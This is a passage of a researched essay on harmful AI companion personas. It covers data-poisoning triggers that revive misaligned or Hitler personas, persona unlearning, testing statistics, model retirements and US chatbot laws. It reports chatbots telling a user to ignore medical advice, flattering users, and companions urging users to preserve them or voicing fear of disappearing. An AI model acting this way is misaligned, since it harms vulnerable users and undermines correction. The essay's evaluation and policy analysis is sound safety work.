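The effect was far larger when one training set mixed the bad and benign examples, as might happen if a company failed to notice some faulty data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the plain questions but to 22.3% of those with the coding template. GPT-4.1 did so for under 2.1% of the plain questions and 31.2% of those with the template. A mix with only 5% insecure code still led to some misaligned answers when the template was used.

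The subject of a conversation can also be a trigger. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In a companion app, the trigger might be talk of a break-up or food, if most of the bad replies in the training data came from those conversations.

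### Role-play instructions as triggers

The experiment with a persona based on Hitler may be the most relevant of these, because role-play is central to many companion apps. The researchers trained models on about 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for those 90 answers all asked for an unusual format. When the researchers later used that format to ask the trained models their name, the models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

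The researchers then tried a preventive method called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that explains the odd behaviour, so the model has less reason to adopt it as its normal character. They used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The method worked in nine of ten models when the researchers tested them without a system prompt. They left the tenth out of the analysis. But when they put the instruction back, the other nine called themselves Hitler nearly every time.

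Less obvious prompts also brought the persona back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of replies. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the opposite of the training instruction, worked as a trigger. The effect on harmful answers in general was weaker. Inoculated models gave harmful answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the training instruction, compared with 11% for models that were not inoculated. A differently worded inoculation suppressed the persona in every model, and only very similar wording revived it. Dubiński and colleagues therefore present the results as a range of possible outcomes rather than a pattern to expect.

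In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, then gave it a series of system prompts that did not ask for anything malicious. One of these system prompts produced especially many misaligned answers. It was nearly identical to two of the three passages that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler, the ones about political correctness and the tone of the post. Ordinary GPT-4.1 did not become misaligned under the same prompt.

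This is part of the comparison that xAI never published, and it suggests such lines are dangerous mainly when training has left a harmful tendency for them to bring out. It doesn't show that Grok's training had left one. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 with their eight standard questions and did not show it extremist threads from X.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial. They used supervised fine-tuning and did not test the reinforcement learning that companies also use. They also point out that the repairs may still be worth using, because the repairs often eliminated harmful answers on ordinary prompts and reduced them on prompts with a trigger. Some changes to the training weakened the triggers further. In one experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's cut misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%.

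An earlier study they cite, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, used a more realistic training process. In that study, safety training eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks by itself.

### Forgetting the answers but keeping the persona

Testers can also go wrong by checking only the replies that got the company into trouble. *LLM Persona Unlearning* shows this with a benchmark of six models and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. Another AI model grades each reply from 0 to 4 for how strongly it shows the persona. If $\bar{L}$ is the average grade, the forgetting score is

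$$F = 25\,(4 - \bar{L})$$

A model that shows the persona fully in every reply scores 0, and one that never shows it scores 100.

In a short trial on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tried to remove the impolite persona. One standard method, which trains a model away from a list of unwanted answers, reduced the model's measured ability to reproduce the original rude answers from 0.219 to 0.042. But the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5, which corresponds to an average rudeness of 3.66 out of 4. The model had partly lost the old rude answers and was writing new ones, so a company can't verify a repair just by replaying the screenshots that users posted. The same method reached a forgetting score of 49 in a longer run, so the short trial doesn't prove that it always fails.

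Two other methods in the trial had much better scores, 73.7 and 75.0, but the grader could assess only 19 and 3 of their 250 replies because the training had ruined the models' ability to write. A model that produces nonsense would pass a test that counts only harmful replies.

The researchers' own method did better. In the full run, it raised the forgetting score for the impolite persona to 100 and the replies stayed coherent, but the model's average on four tests of general ability fell from 68.65 to 63.75. The method was less reliable for sycophancy: the forgetting score dropped from 99.5 to 75.5 when another AI had five attempts at rewording each request and the researchers counted the most sycophantic reply.

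All these scores describe what a model writes. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, looked for what remains inside. They distinguish deletion, where the information is gone from every layer of the network, from suppression, where the inner layers still hold it but the output no longer shows it. They worked with image classifiers, and applied 12 methods to make a network forget one class of picture, such as birds. Then they restored the features for that class in a middle layer:

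$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{unl}})$$

Here $h_{\text{unl}}$ is a feature's activity in the network after the forgetting, $h_{\text{orig}}$ is its activity in the original network, and $\alpha$, set to 10 in these tests, is the strength of the push. If the network recognises birds again, Jang and colleagues conclude that the method only suppressed the information.

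Most of the methods failed this test. Even a network retrained without any bird pictures went from recognising none of them to more than 95%, because its training had started from a general-purpose model that had already learned what birds look like. A method that reset some of the inner layers left no recognition that could be restored.

The test copies activity from the original network and amplifies it, so it may supply some of the information it recovers. A recovery still shows that the later layers can use that information. Jang and colleagues leave language models to future work, so their percentages don't apply directly to chatbots. But the retraining result fits the evidence that language models keep the harmful characters they learned in pretraining, so deletion in this sense is probably too much to demand of a companion app.

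### How many clean tests are enough?

The formula for bad replies in Bing's long chats also applies to tests. If a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent tests is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. At the 0.41% that Dubiński and colleagues measured, 100 tests have about a 34% chance of showing the fault, and a tester needs about 730 tests for a 95% chance.

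After a series of clean tests, one can ask how high the rate could still be. The chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So with 95% confidence, the true rate is below about $3/n$. The table applies this bound to a product with 10 million replies.

| Clean tests in a row | Highest rate they leave open | Bad replies that rate would mean in 10 million |
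|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 730 | 0.41% | 41,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

The last column is an upper limit, and the real number could be zero. But a product that passes 100 tests could still show the harmful persona in many of its millions of conversations.

These figures assume that the tests resemble real use, which a conditional fault makes difficult. Let $f$ be the share of prompts that resemble the bad training data, $p_1$ the rate of bad replies to those prompts, and $p_0$ the rate for all others. The overall rate is

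$$p = f p_1 + (1 - f)\,p_0$$

If 1% of prompts resemble the bad data, $p_1$ is 0.41% and $p_0$ is zero, the overall rate is 0.0041%, or 410 bad replies in 10 million. A tester would need about 73,000 randomly chosen prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reply, but only about 730 if they knew the trigger and used only prompts that resemble the bad data. The most practical reason for a company to disclose what caused a failure is that outsiders can then check the repair with a hundredth as many prompts.

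A large number of test replies gives less assurance if they all answer the same few questions. In the experiment with 10,000 benign examples, a tester who left out the two sensitive questions would have found almost no bad replies, however often they asked the other six. If the AI model that grades the replies catches only one bad reply in three, the upper bound on the rate of bad replies rises from $3/n$ to about $9/n$.

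### Why companions need long tests

In January 2026, two American consumer groups, U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, published tests of five popular therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026, *No license required*). One researcher posed as an adult who took an antidepressant and was unhappy with it, and had a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

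One therapist character and the psychiatrist character would both have passed a test that ended after 60 messages. When the user first suggested stopping the medicine, at the 48th message, the therapist character asked about side effects and whether they had spoken to their doctor. About 50 messages later, it gave them a schedule for reducing the dose. When the user then said their psychiatrist thought the medicine was good for them, it answered, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." At the 56th message, the psychiatrist character warned against stopping, and at about the 90th it still recommended talking to the user's own psychiatrist. By about the 150th, it was offering to plan the reduction itself.

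One conversation per character can't show how often this happens. The user also grew more determined as the conversation went on, so length may not have been the only cause. To separate the two, a tester could ask the same question at the start of some conversations and after 100 neutral messages in others.

The length of a conversation probably matters in itself. Hengesbach and Winters quote OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". They also quote a researcher at Anthropic, who told TechCrunch that in a long conversation a model's replies depend more on what it and the user have already written than on the assistant character it learned in training.

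Some changes take weeks and can't be detected from a single reply. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. An AI model sorted the users' messages into five states, such as distress or asking for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven types, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers used these labels to estimate $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that a chatbot gives a reply of type $a$ to a user in state $s$.

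Only the GPT-4.1 data could show changes over time. In that part of the study, 110 people used the model once a week for four weeks, through a study chatbot that remembered earlier sessions and had only a minimal system prompt. When users expressed inner distress, the probability that the chatbot asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points from the first week to the last. Replies that set limits, referred the user elsewhere or challenged them became more common, but challenges accounted for only 8% of the increase.

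The study did not measure whether users were worse off, and asking fewer questions is not necessarily harmful. It also does not show whether Replika or Character.AI drifted, because the researchers had only conversations that those apps' users chose to donate. The AI model that sorted the replies caught only about a third of those that set limits, referred users elsewhere or challenged them, although a check with a second model confirmed the trend. Still, a company that tested this chatbot only in its first week would have missed a large change in how it treated distressed people. That change would have mattered more if the chatbot had become more flattering or possessive.

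The three products also responded to distress differently. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika asked questions, and Character.AI had no dominant type of reply, probably because the data combined many characters. A company that builds a companion on someone else's model therefore has to test the finished product, with its own prompt and memory, rather than rely on the model maker's test results.

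### What to publish before calling a failure resolved

A company that says it has fixed a harmful persona should publish the following evidence. Outsiders can check much of it without access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

1. How often the behaviour occurred before and after the repair on the same varied set of prompts, with the number of tests and the highest rate the results leave open. If the company publishes the prompts, outsiders can repeat the second half through the app. They can repeat the first half only if the company keeps the faulty version available to them.
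2. Results for prompts that resemble the cause, such as the faulty instructions, the subjects of the bad training data, and similar wording with the opposite meaning. Outsiders can test these once the company has named the cause.
3. Results from long conversations and from accounts with weeks of stored memories, with the same questions asked early and late. Outsiders can do this too, as the consumer groups did on a small scale, but it takes time and many accounts.
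4. Results with the output filter and the company's system prompt switched off. Outsiders can't do this in a companion app. They can come close if the company also sells the same model to developers without those layers.
5. Evidence that the repaired companion still gives coherent and useful replies. Anybody with an account can check this.
6. For a fault in training, a comparison of the faulty and repaired models' internal features. This requires the weights, so the company has to do it or give an independent evaluator access. The methods are too new for a clean result here to make up for a bad one in the other tests.

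## What harm can the repair itself do?

A repair that passes every test still changes a character that some people have talked to every day for months. Losing the old character can hurt those who depended on it, even if it had been harming other users. Luka and OpenAI both removed a persona without warning and later restored part of it.

### Replika loses its romantic side

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content on Replika. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) uses press reports to reconstruct what happened next. Companions that used to join in erotic role-play now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why their companions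 had changed or for how long. Some described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their original Replika, including erotic role-play. *AI Gossip* (2025), a paper on chatbots that gossip about people, reports that Luka restored only some erotic features, and only for paying users.

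The restriction may also have done some good, since harassment complaints in app-store reviews fell after it. It seems to have ended unwanted advances for some users, along with relationships that others had chosen. Replika's relationship settings should have limited advances to users who wanted them, but they had not done so reliably, so removing the feature for everybody was the safer choice.

### Why a changed companion feels like a lost one

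To measure the reaction, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts written in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika, and used software to label their mood. After 3 February, the number of posts rose from about 93 to about 374 a day, and the negative share rose from a quarter to 38%. Posts containing phrases from a mental-health dictionary, such as "I want to die", increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

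The share of negative posts did not rise like this in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the time of year and routine complaints about updates probably don't explain the rise. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad, and in 60 of them the writer linked the sadness to changes in their Replika. The counts are still a poor measure of how many users suffered, because people who had lost a partner had more reason to post than people who were relieved.

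The researchers explain the reaction by identity discontinuity, the perception that a companion is no longer the same one. They cite earlier work on how people judge whether someone, such as a relative with a neurodegenerative disease, is still the same person. Changes in morality or personality seem to make people doubt this more than memory loss does. Repairing a harmful persona means changing its values and manner, so the repair itself may make the companion seem like a different one.

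In a test of this idea, 320 users of companion apps imagined that an update had just arrived. Some read that their companion had stayed the same, and others that it had become cold and lost interest in deep conversation. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. The table shows how strongly they expected to mourn the original companion, on a 100-point scale.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to revert |
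|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to revert lowered mourning by about 12 points when the companion had turned cold, but mourning was still far higher than among people whose companion had not changed. When nothing had changed, the same offer raised mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. In the researchers' statistical model, the sense of a lost identity accounted for nearly all of the effect on mourning. This last finding is weaker evidence because participants answered the questions about identity and mourning together, and about an event they had only imagined.

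Another experiment, with 302 users, tested updates that made the companion more capable. When the companion only got better at understanding language, users' mourning score was 21.4, compared with 13.9 when nothing changed. When it could also talk to thousands of people at once and be in love with hundreds of them, the score rose to 40.0, even though participants still rated the companion as technically better. So a company can't assume that users will welcome a safer persona because it performs better on tests.

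Committed users would probably feel such a change more strongly. In a survey of 101 Replika users from Reddit, respondents felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users, asked to imagine losing various things, expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite game character but less than a pet. Both groups came from Replika communities, so they reflect its enthusiasts more than its average customer.

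### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) noted that GPT-4o disappeared from ordinary ChatGPT accounts as soon as they received GPT-5, with "no deprecation period at all", and that old GPT-4o conversations opened in the new model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

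Altman relented within about a day. On 8 August he said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while OpenAI watched how many did, according to a post that Willison reproduces. (Platformer dates the promise to 10 August.) By 12 August the model was back by default for all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

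Six months later, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It announced the decision on 29 January 2026, giving users 15 days' notice before the model was due to be removed on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If the figure includes people on the free plan, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, the share among subscribers was higher.

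Business and education customers had more time. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they kept GPT-4o inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that enterprise and education workspaces can also turn on some older models for a limited period if their "workflows rely on a previous model". OpenAI clearly understands that people need time to adjust when a model they rely on disappears, but it gave organisations more time than it gave people who relied on the model for company.

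In its January notice, OpenAI said when it would retire GPT-4o and acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some users. It did not mention the sycophancy it had admitted in May 2025. Users who had confided in GPT-4o therefore learned that a less popular product was closing, but the notice gave them no reason to reconsider its advice.

### Users who worked around the change

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people in relationships with general assistants, mainly ChatGPT. Between October and December 2025 they collected 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, analysed 43 survey responses and interviewed 13 people. None of the 13 had set out to find a partner. They had started using the assistants for job applications or creative writing, or out of curiosity.

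About a third of the forum's discussion was about model changes and coping with them. The forum's mood had been slowly improving before GPT-5 and slowly worsened afterwards, with only a small change at the launch. Participants said unexplained updates and new safety limits had left their companions "censored" or "lobotomized". Many blamed the company, as if it were stopping the companion from speaking freely. Others liked the new model better, and one was glad their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

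Most participants who disliked the change didn't leave. They repeated "anchor words" from earlier chats to bring back the old manner. One wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid setting off a safety filter. Others copied their memory files and custom instructions into Claude, Gemini, Grok or a model on their own computer. Many said their companion had encouraged the move, and some companions produced messages about panic or a fear of disappearing. Knox and colleagues describe making people protective of the AI as a harmful trait, and the repair seems to have brought it out in these cases.

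Lee and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to end these relationships when a company puts obstacles in their way. Their sample can't support such a general claim, because people who gave up and left were less likely to be on the forum or answer the survey. The sample does show that a company can overestimate its success if it counts harmful replies only in its own product. If users rebuild the persona on a model with weaker limits, the company's figures improve but those users may be no safer.

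### Memory, outages and younger users

Users can also feel they have lost a companion when it forgets things or goes offline. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, analysed 14,081 posts and comments from Replika's Reddit forum that matched keywords for bugs. Their data end on 1 January 2021, so users' anger in 2023 can't have influenced them. Half of the posts and comments contained intimate language such as "I love" or "trust", and 866 concerned lost progress, for example when Replika forgot something.

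The researchers conclude that bugs hurt users emotionally. This is plausible, but their figures support it only weakly. The average mood score was slightly positive in every category of bug, and a search for "I love" also finds people who love the app. The study is better evidence that users already described Replika in the language of relationships when the technology was much cruder.

Teenagers seem to react similarly, though this evidence also comes from posts. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as likely written by people aged 13 to 17. The posts repeatedly discussed platform changes and service interruptions, and writers described grief or guilt even when they knew the companion was artificial. They also described emotional dependence and companions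 replacing other people. Losing a companion might therefore benefit a teenager in the long run and still cause real distress at the time.

### Does advance notice help?

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 changes that companies made to AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026. In 20 cases the company gave no adequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export chats, temporary access to the old model or a refund. Five of the changes, all made for safety or regulatory reasons, narrowed what users could say to the companion or receive from it. None of these five came with adequate notice.

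For 19 of the changes, the researchers used software to detect signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments written from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They adjusted for earlier trends and for the mood on three unrelated forums. After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 11%, though the uncertainty range includes zero. When a change removed something that had sustained the relationship, the rise in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger than for other changes.

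When the company offered no practical help, the immediate rise in the odds of loneliness was 49% larger, with a plausible range from 7% to about 108%. Lack of notice made no detectable difference at first, but expressions of depression then grew faster, by about 1.4% a day. This is weak evidence against giving notice, because the study used one start date for each change and did not separate the announcement from the change. It therefore can't show whether a warning reduced distress or spread it over a longer time. The study also included most changes only if users had visibly complained, which leaves out those that went smoothly.

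An experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, gives more support for warning people in advance. People felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended than when it ended suddenly, especially if they were more attached. But losing a companion after two years may be quite different from reaching the end of an experiment.

### How long may a harmful version keep running?

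Notice gives attached users time to adjust, but it also keeps a harmful persona in use. Let $h$ be the number of people whom the old version seriously harms each day, and let $L(n)$ be the number whom its removal seriously harms after $n$ days' notice. On a simple count, notice is worth giving when

$$h\,n < L(0) - L(n)$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that suddenly removing a persona would seriously harm 2,000 people and that giving two weeks' notice would reduce this to 1,200. The notice would spare 800 people, so it is worthwhile if the persona harms fewer than about 57 people a day while it stays up. The delay would harm 140 people at 10 a day but 2,800 at 200 a day, in which case the company should remove the persona at once.

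The formula gives a suicide attempt the same weight as two miserable weeks, though the attempt is worse. A company that finds its companion encouraging self-harm or sending sexual messages to children should therefore stop those replies immediately, however many people like the character. The numbers in the formula are also very hard to estimate. The New York Times's count of mental health crises among ChatGPT users doesn't show how many of them GPT-4o caused, and nobody has published a comparable count for GPT-4o's removal.

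A company can often reduce the harm without completely ending users' relationships with the character. It can close the old version to new users and minors, block its most dangerous replies, and leave the rest of the character in place until a fixed date. Character.AI partly did this in 2025, when it took 27 days to phase out open-ended chat for teenagers. Even so, Do and colleagues report that later research found some users were highly distressed by the loss.

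If the behaviour is acceptable for adults who ask for it, as with erotic role-play, the company can restore it as an option. Luka was sensible to do this as part of its retreat in March 2023, provided it kept the feature away from people who had never wanted it. Letting users revert makes much less sense when the fault is flattery, because the people most convinced by the old persona may be the keenest to have it back.

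Letting users export their chats is a more limited form of help. Inflection, the company behind the assistant Pi, let users save their conversations when it shifted its focus to business customers. An export preserves memories, as well as evidence if a user later wants to complain. It also makes a harmful persona easier to rebuild elsewhere, but Lee and colleagues' participants were already copying their records by hand, so withholding exports would mainly stop people with less technical skill. Do and colleagues counted a company as helpful if it offered any one kind of support, so their results don't show how much exports contribute.

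The company should also say plainly what it changed and why. Replika's "let's change the subject" sounded like a rejection by the companion. Luka could easily have explained in an app notice, outside the character's voice, that it had removed the feature for everyone and that the user had done nothing wrong.

Some users will need to talk to a human. In 2023, moderators on Reddit had to direct distressed Replika users to suicide hotlines, although Luka knew the date of the change and could reach every user. A company planning such a change can put local crisis contacts in the app beforehand and have trained staff answer messages in the first weeks, when measured distress tends to be highest.

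### Should a company preserve an attachment it should not have encouraged?

One objection to a gentle transition is that it prolongs the original wrong. If people became attached to a persona because the company made it flattering or possessive, every extra week deepens the attachment and may bring in another subscription payment. The suspicion is reasonable because OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to paying users and set no end date at the time. On this view, the company should apologise and end the relationship.

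An attachment gives nobody a permanent claim to a harmful product, but a sudden ending would hurt the user, who is least to blame for the design. A doctor who has wrongly kept a patient on a sedative for years should stop prescribing it, but by reducing the dose gradually, because stopping overnight can be dangerous. The attachment may also have done some good. Participants in the study by Lee and colleagues described feeling less lonely and getting help with trauma. A clinical psychologist told Fortune (2026) that socially ostracised or neurodivergent people could use GPT-4o to practise social skills, and that some very attached users might grieve for it.

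The comparison with the doctor works only if the dose goes down. A company that claims to be easing people off a persona should announce the final date at the start, stop advertising the persona and stop charging for access to it. It should also prevent the persona from pleading to be kept.

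## What must companies already report, and to whom?

When Replika's companions changed in 2023, no American law on chatbots required its maker, Luka, to tell users why. New York passed the first such law in 2025 and California followed the same year, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislature. Governors signed another 16 chatbot bills in the first seven months of 2026.

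Most duties in these laws concern general notices, such as a reminder that the companion is not human. Some laws also require companies to report to a regulator. Laws much more rarely require companies to tell the people who received a harmful reply. The closest example, in California, covers only children and does not apply until July 2027.

### Which companions the laws cover

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, some video-game characters, and smart speakers that don't form relationships.

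New York defines AI companions more narrowly. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), a system qualifies only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted emotional questions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

Replika seems to meet both definitions. ChatGPT can sustain a relationship and people use it for much more than work, so it probably falls under California's law, but OpenAI could argue that New York's exemption applies. According to JCOTS, some analysts worry that even California's list of exemptions will cover mainstream chatbots. The word "only" in that list makes this less likely, but no available court decision settles the question.

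### What the public and ordinary users learn

New York requires operators of AI companions to notify users that they are not talking to a human. According to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing one.

California requires companies to tell adults that a chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Under that test, the people who need the notice most could go without it. Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after setting out to meet Meta's "Big sis Billie", had cognitive impairments, and a company might argue that a reasonable person would have recognised the chatbot. New York avoids this argument by requiring a notice every three hours, but the persona may still claim to be real in every message in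 between.

SB 243 also requires companies to publish details of how they prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. A parent can use this information to compare products before choosing one, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards have worked recently.

### The number California collects

From 1 July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish data from the reports. Each company must state how many times in the previous calendar year it referred users to a crisis service. It must also describe its procedures for responding to suicidal users and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with them.

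The number of referrals is a poor measure of a persona failure. Suppose 10,000 people mention suicide to a companion in a year and it refers 9,500 of them to a hotline. If a faulty update makes it encourage 100 of those 9,500 to harm themselves instead, the company will report 9,400 referrals, which could look like a slight drop in the number of users in crisis. If a separate detector sends the referrals while the chatbot encourages self-harm, the figure won't change.

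According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required companies to count how often a chatbot brought up suicidal ideation or actions with a user, and to undergo regular independent audits. The enacted law requires neither, and the annual report it mandates "shall include only the information listed". A company that wanted to disclose a persona failure would therefore have to do so elsewhere.

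New York's law doesn't require companies to file an annual report. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, an archived copy, lists five sections, on definitions, prohibitions and requirements, notifications, enforcement and severability. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reports that the fines will help fund suicide prevention. Her office must rely on complaints, press reports or its own investigations to find violations.

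New York's main safety duty also concerns what the user says. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including by referring them to a crisis service. A companion that encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts would hardly be addressing them, even if it also displayed a hotline number. The duty applies less clearly when the companion raises self-harm with a user who has not mentioned it.

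Other states have mostly followed California. JCOTS says Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington modelled proposals on SB 243. Common provisions in state bills include crisis procedures, limits on claiming to be a licensed professional, and reports on safety measures or adverse incidents. JCOTS warns that vague terms such as "reasonable efforts" will be hard to enforce without a technical agency to interpret them, and that attorneys general often lack the staff.

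JCOTS recommends that Virginia require companies to tell two state health agencies about adverse incidents, including inappropriate replies to people in crisis, and to submit a yearly report on users' complaints. Regulators could then compare the complaints with the incidents the company disclosed. The recommendation alone would not inform users about those incidents.

### Adam's Law and the duty to tell a parent

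California went further for children on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. The company publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

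The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is unusually direct about personas. Companies that let children use their companions must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or human, or discouraging the child from taking breaks. They must also try to prevent excessive flattery. A sycophantic update like the one OpenAI released in April 2025 could therefore raise a legal question in California, but only for users under 18.

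Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion, the company must assess the risks to children and document how it reduced them. A substantial modification is an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". A changed personality might qualify, but the definition doesn't mention personality. The flattery in GPT-4o came from changes that each looked beneficial on its own. The text has no explicit exception for urgent fixes. Rolling back to a version the company has already assessed would be easier to justify than rushing out a new one.

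If a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that would risk serious harm to the child) or connect the child directly to a crisis line, or both. A company that chooses the crisis line need not tell a parent at that point.

If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations", it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. This is the closest any provision comes to requiring notice to an affected user, but it applies only after severe harm, and after a death the parent will often know before the company does. The text doesn't specify what the notice must contain, so a company could report the self-harm without explaining that its chatbot had encouraged it.

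Parents also cannot sue under Adam's Law over a missing notice of this kind, because its private right of action covers a different section. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Preserved records may be more useful to parents than the notice, because without them, deleting the child's account would destroy evidence of what the companion wrote.

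Adam's Law also requires independent child-safety audits, the first by 1 January 2029 for companions already on the market. The company must send a summary to the attorney general within 30 business days of receiving an audit and publish a shorter summary within 90 days. The attorney general can request the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. Until 2032, the audit requirement exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including the makers of most dedicated companion apps.

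From July 2027, companies must accept reports from third parties about risks to children, and by January 2028 the attorney general must open a public complaint channel. Neither provision requires anyone to warn other users whose companions may have the same fault.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's protections for known minors, including break reminders every three hours and measures against sexual images. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties don't begin until 1 July. On a plain reading, neither set of protections will apply in the six months between, although SB 243's general crisis procedures will continue.

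New York's legislature passed another bill on AI companions and minors in June 2026. The governor had not yet approved it when Bloomberg Government published *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Child-safety groups supported the bill, while the state's Business Council argued that it would effectively ban minors from useful online tools. Their dispute was about what minors may use rather than what companies must disclose after a failure.

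### Would a persona failure count as a frontier-model incident?

California and New York have separate laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. Lawmakers wrote the incident-reporting rules in these laws mainly for catastrophes, so they may not cover a persona failure.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

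The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them, that result in death or injury. In May 2025 somebody at xAI changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, but not its weights, and no injury is known to have followed. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, a test that flattering a user wouldn't meet.

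Another category is harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with weapons of mass destruction, evaded its developer's control, or carried out certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. If a companion encouraged thousands of people to harm themselves and 60 died, prosecutors who wanted to use this category would probably have to treat the separate conversations as one incident and argue that encouraging suicide was equivalent to murder or assault.

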